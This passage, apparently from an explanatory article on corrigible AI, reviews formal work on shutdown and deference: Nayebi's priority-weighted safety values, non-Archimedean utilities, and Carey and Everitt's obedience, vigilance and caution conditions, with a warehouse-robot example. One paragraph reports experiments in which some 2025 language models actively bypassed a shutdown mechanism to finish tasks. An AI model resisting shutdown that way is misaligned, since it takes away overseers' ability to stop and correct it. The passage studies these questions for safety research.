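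Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives such a reason by scoring the system separately on five things in order of priority: waiting for the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The task score is capped, and the weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. The system never compares the person's accuracy with its own confidence, so Nayebi's proof holds however often the person is irrational. This scoring also removes the effect Garber and colleagues found, in which giving the person more information can make an assistant defer less. If the system learns the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error.

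*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* combines the two approaches. The robot learns from the person's choices when to defer about its task, but a shutdown order takes absolute priority. With ordinary utilities, a valuable enough task could outweigh any finite penalty for ignoring the order, so the paper makes the penalty infinitely larger than the value of any task. Nayebi's framework can use finite weights because its task score is limited.

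Telling a system to obey is much weaker than either design. The same paper describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues on 2025 language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the models actively bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of tasks. For most models, an instruction to allow shutdown worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

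### What obedience requires of the person

An obedient system can still do harm if nobody tells it to stop. Nayebi proves that a system can meet every condition for accepting correction and still leave people worse off on average. Carey and Everitt give three conditions that together rule this out. The system must be *obedient*, shutting down whenever the person asks. The person must be *vigilant*, asking for shutdown whenever she expects, given what she knows, that it would be better than continuing. The system must also be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would do no harm on average, so it cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

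Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person says stop and an obedient system stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. This proves that the outcome is on average at least as good as always shutting down, and caution means that always shutting down is no worse than zero.

A vigilant operator can still allow an accident if she lacks information the robot has. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game* describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but its operator cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard like this, and values the job at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The expected value is +49, so she lets the robot go ahead, and the stack falls. She was vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. The paper proposes that both sides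 understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, so that she can treat the question as a warning.

Vigilance also doesn't require her to be right about good actions, because she may stop the system as often as she likes. Carey and Everitt set stricter conditions for a system that learns her values. They show that it will shut down when it should if it knows her values for certain, knows everything she has observed, can reliably shut itself down, and works with someone who never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a nervous supervisor who stops the system too often, though she would be safe with an obedient one.

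A supervisor of an obedient system is dangerous if she stops it too rarely. The guarantee requires her to be vigilant with probability one, so someone who carelessly lets through one bad action in 20 does not meet it. It also requires her constant attention, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge may be impractical. They suggest that AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of her, or systems could explain the consequences of their plans, but they expect some existing methods to fall short of certainty.

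They also propose an algorithm that treats the three conditions as constraints on the system. Checking vigilance and caution exactly would require the person's utility function, and a system with access to that function would have little need of her instructions.
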